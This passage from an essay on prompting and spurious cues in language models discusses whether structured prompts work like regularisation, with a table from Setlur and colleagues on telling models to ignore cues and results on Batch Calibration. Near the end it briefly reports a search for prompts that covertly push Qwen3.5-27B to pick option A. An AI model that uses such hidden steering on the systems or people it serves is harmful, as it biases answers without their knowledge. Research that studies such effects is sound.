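A rule that mixes dimensions multiplies the difference by a matrix M, giving (x₁ − x₂)M, and can enlarge the part that separates the versions. A prompt that only shifted the states might therefore push a model towards "drive" in both versions, while one that enlarged the relevant difference could make its answers depend more on the version. This is only a rough guide, because later layers can turn an equal shift into unequal changes in the answers. Cheng and Kriegeskorte also changed the question the model had to answer and not how it had to reason, so they didn't measure the effect of a structured prompt.

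### How far does the analogy go?

The best argument for the analogy is that regularisation doesn't need an explicit penalty. Early stopping and training on altered copies of the same examples have none, yet both can steer a model away from brittle solutions. A prompt format could similarly make careful solutions more likely. QuaSAR's results on altered problems are consistent with this. Xie, Liang and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, analysed 132,000 prompt variants and found that those with higher average accuracy also gave more stable results. They attribute the stability to technical terms and explicit instructions, both of which a structured prompt contains. Part of the link between accuracy and stability may be automatic, though, because accuracy near 100% has little room to vary.

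But unlike training, a prompt doesn't change the model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) makes this point about test-time remedies in general, which users have to apply again for every new input. A model that has learned to ignore a cue should still ignore it when the user asks a plain question, but one that ignores it only when the prompt has six headings will probably use the cue again once the headings are gone.

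A format also puts no penalty on the cue, and even telling a model to ignore a named cue may not work. In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) told Llama 2, for text, and CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, to ignore a known spurious cue. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on the worst-scoring group of items. The last column shows how well they identified the cue when that was their only task.

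| Task and cue | Plain question | Told to ignore the cue | Identifying the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (negation words) | 76.5 | 78.0 | 92.4 |
| Toxic comments (group mentioned) | 59.3 | 52.8 | 86.7 |
| Type of bird | 59.4 | 61.4 | 90.6 |
| Gender in photos (hair colour) | 77.7 | 86.7 | 95.0 |

Setlur and colleagues conclude that the instruction made no substantial difference, but their results are mixed, with one large gain and one large loss. The gain came from CLIP, which isn't designed to follow instructions, so the improvement may just reflect the new wording. The models could recognise the cues in nearly every case but still couldn't reliably discount them. Training did work when Setlur and colleagues grouped labelled examples by the cues the models had identified, then trained a classifier to minimise its error on the worst-performing group. That objective does penalise reliance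 on the cue, but it needs labelled data and changes parameters.

Finally, a prompt can replace one default with another. This can happen even with a method that works well, such as Batch Calibration, which assumes that all labels are about equally common. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label correct 90% of the time, the method went from slightly better than ordinary prompting to worse, because it removed the model's justified preference for that label. Li and colleagues' instruction to imagine a missing resource had a similar effect on DeepSeek R1, which began to act on constraints that weren't there.

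The new default may not be visible in the prompt. Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that make models choose the first answer option without explicitly telling them to. With prompts built around the idea of coming first, Qwen3.5-27B chose option A at least 98.9% of the time on three benchmarks, more often than with a direct instruction to pick the first answer.
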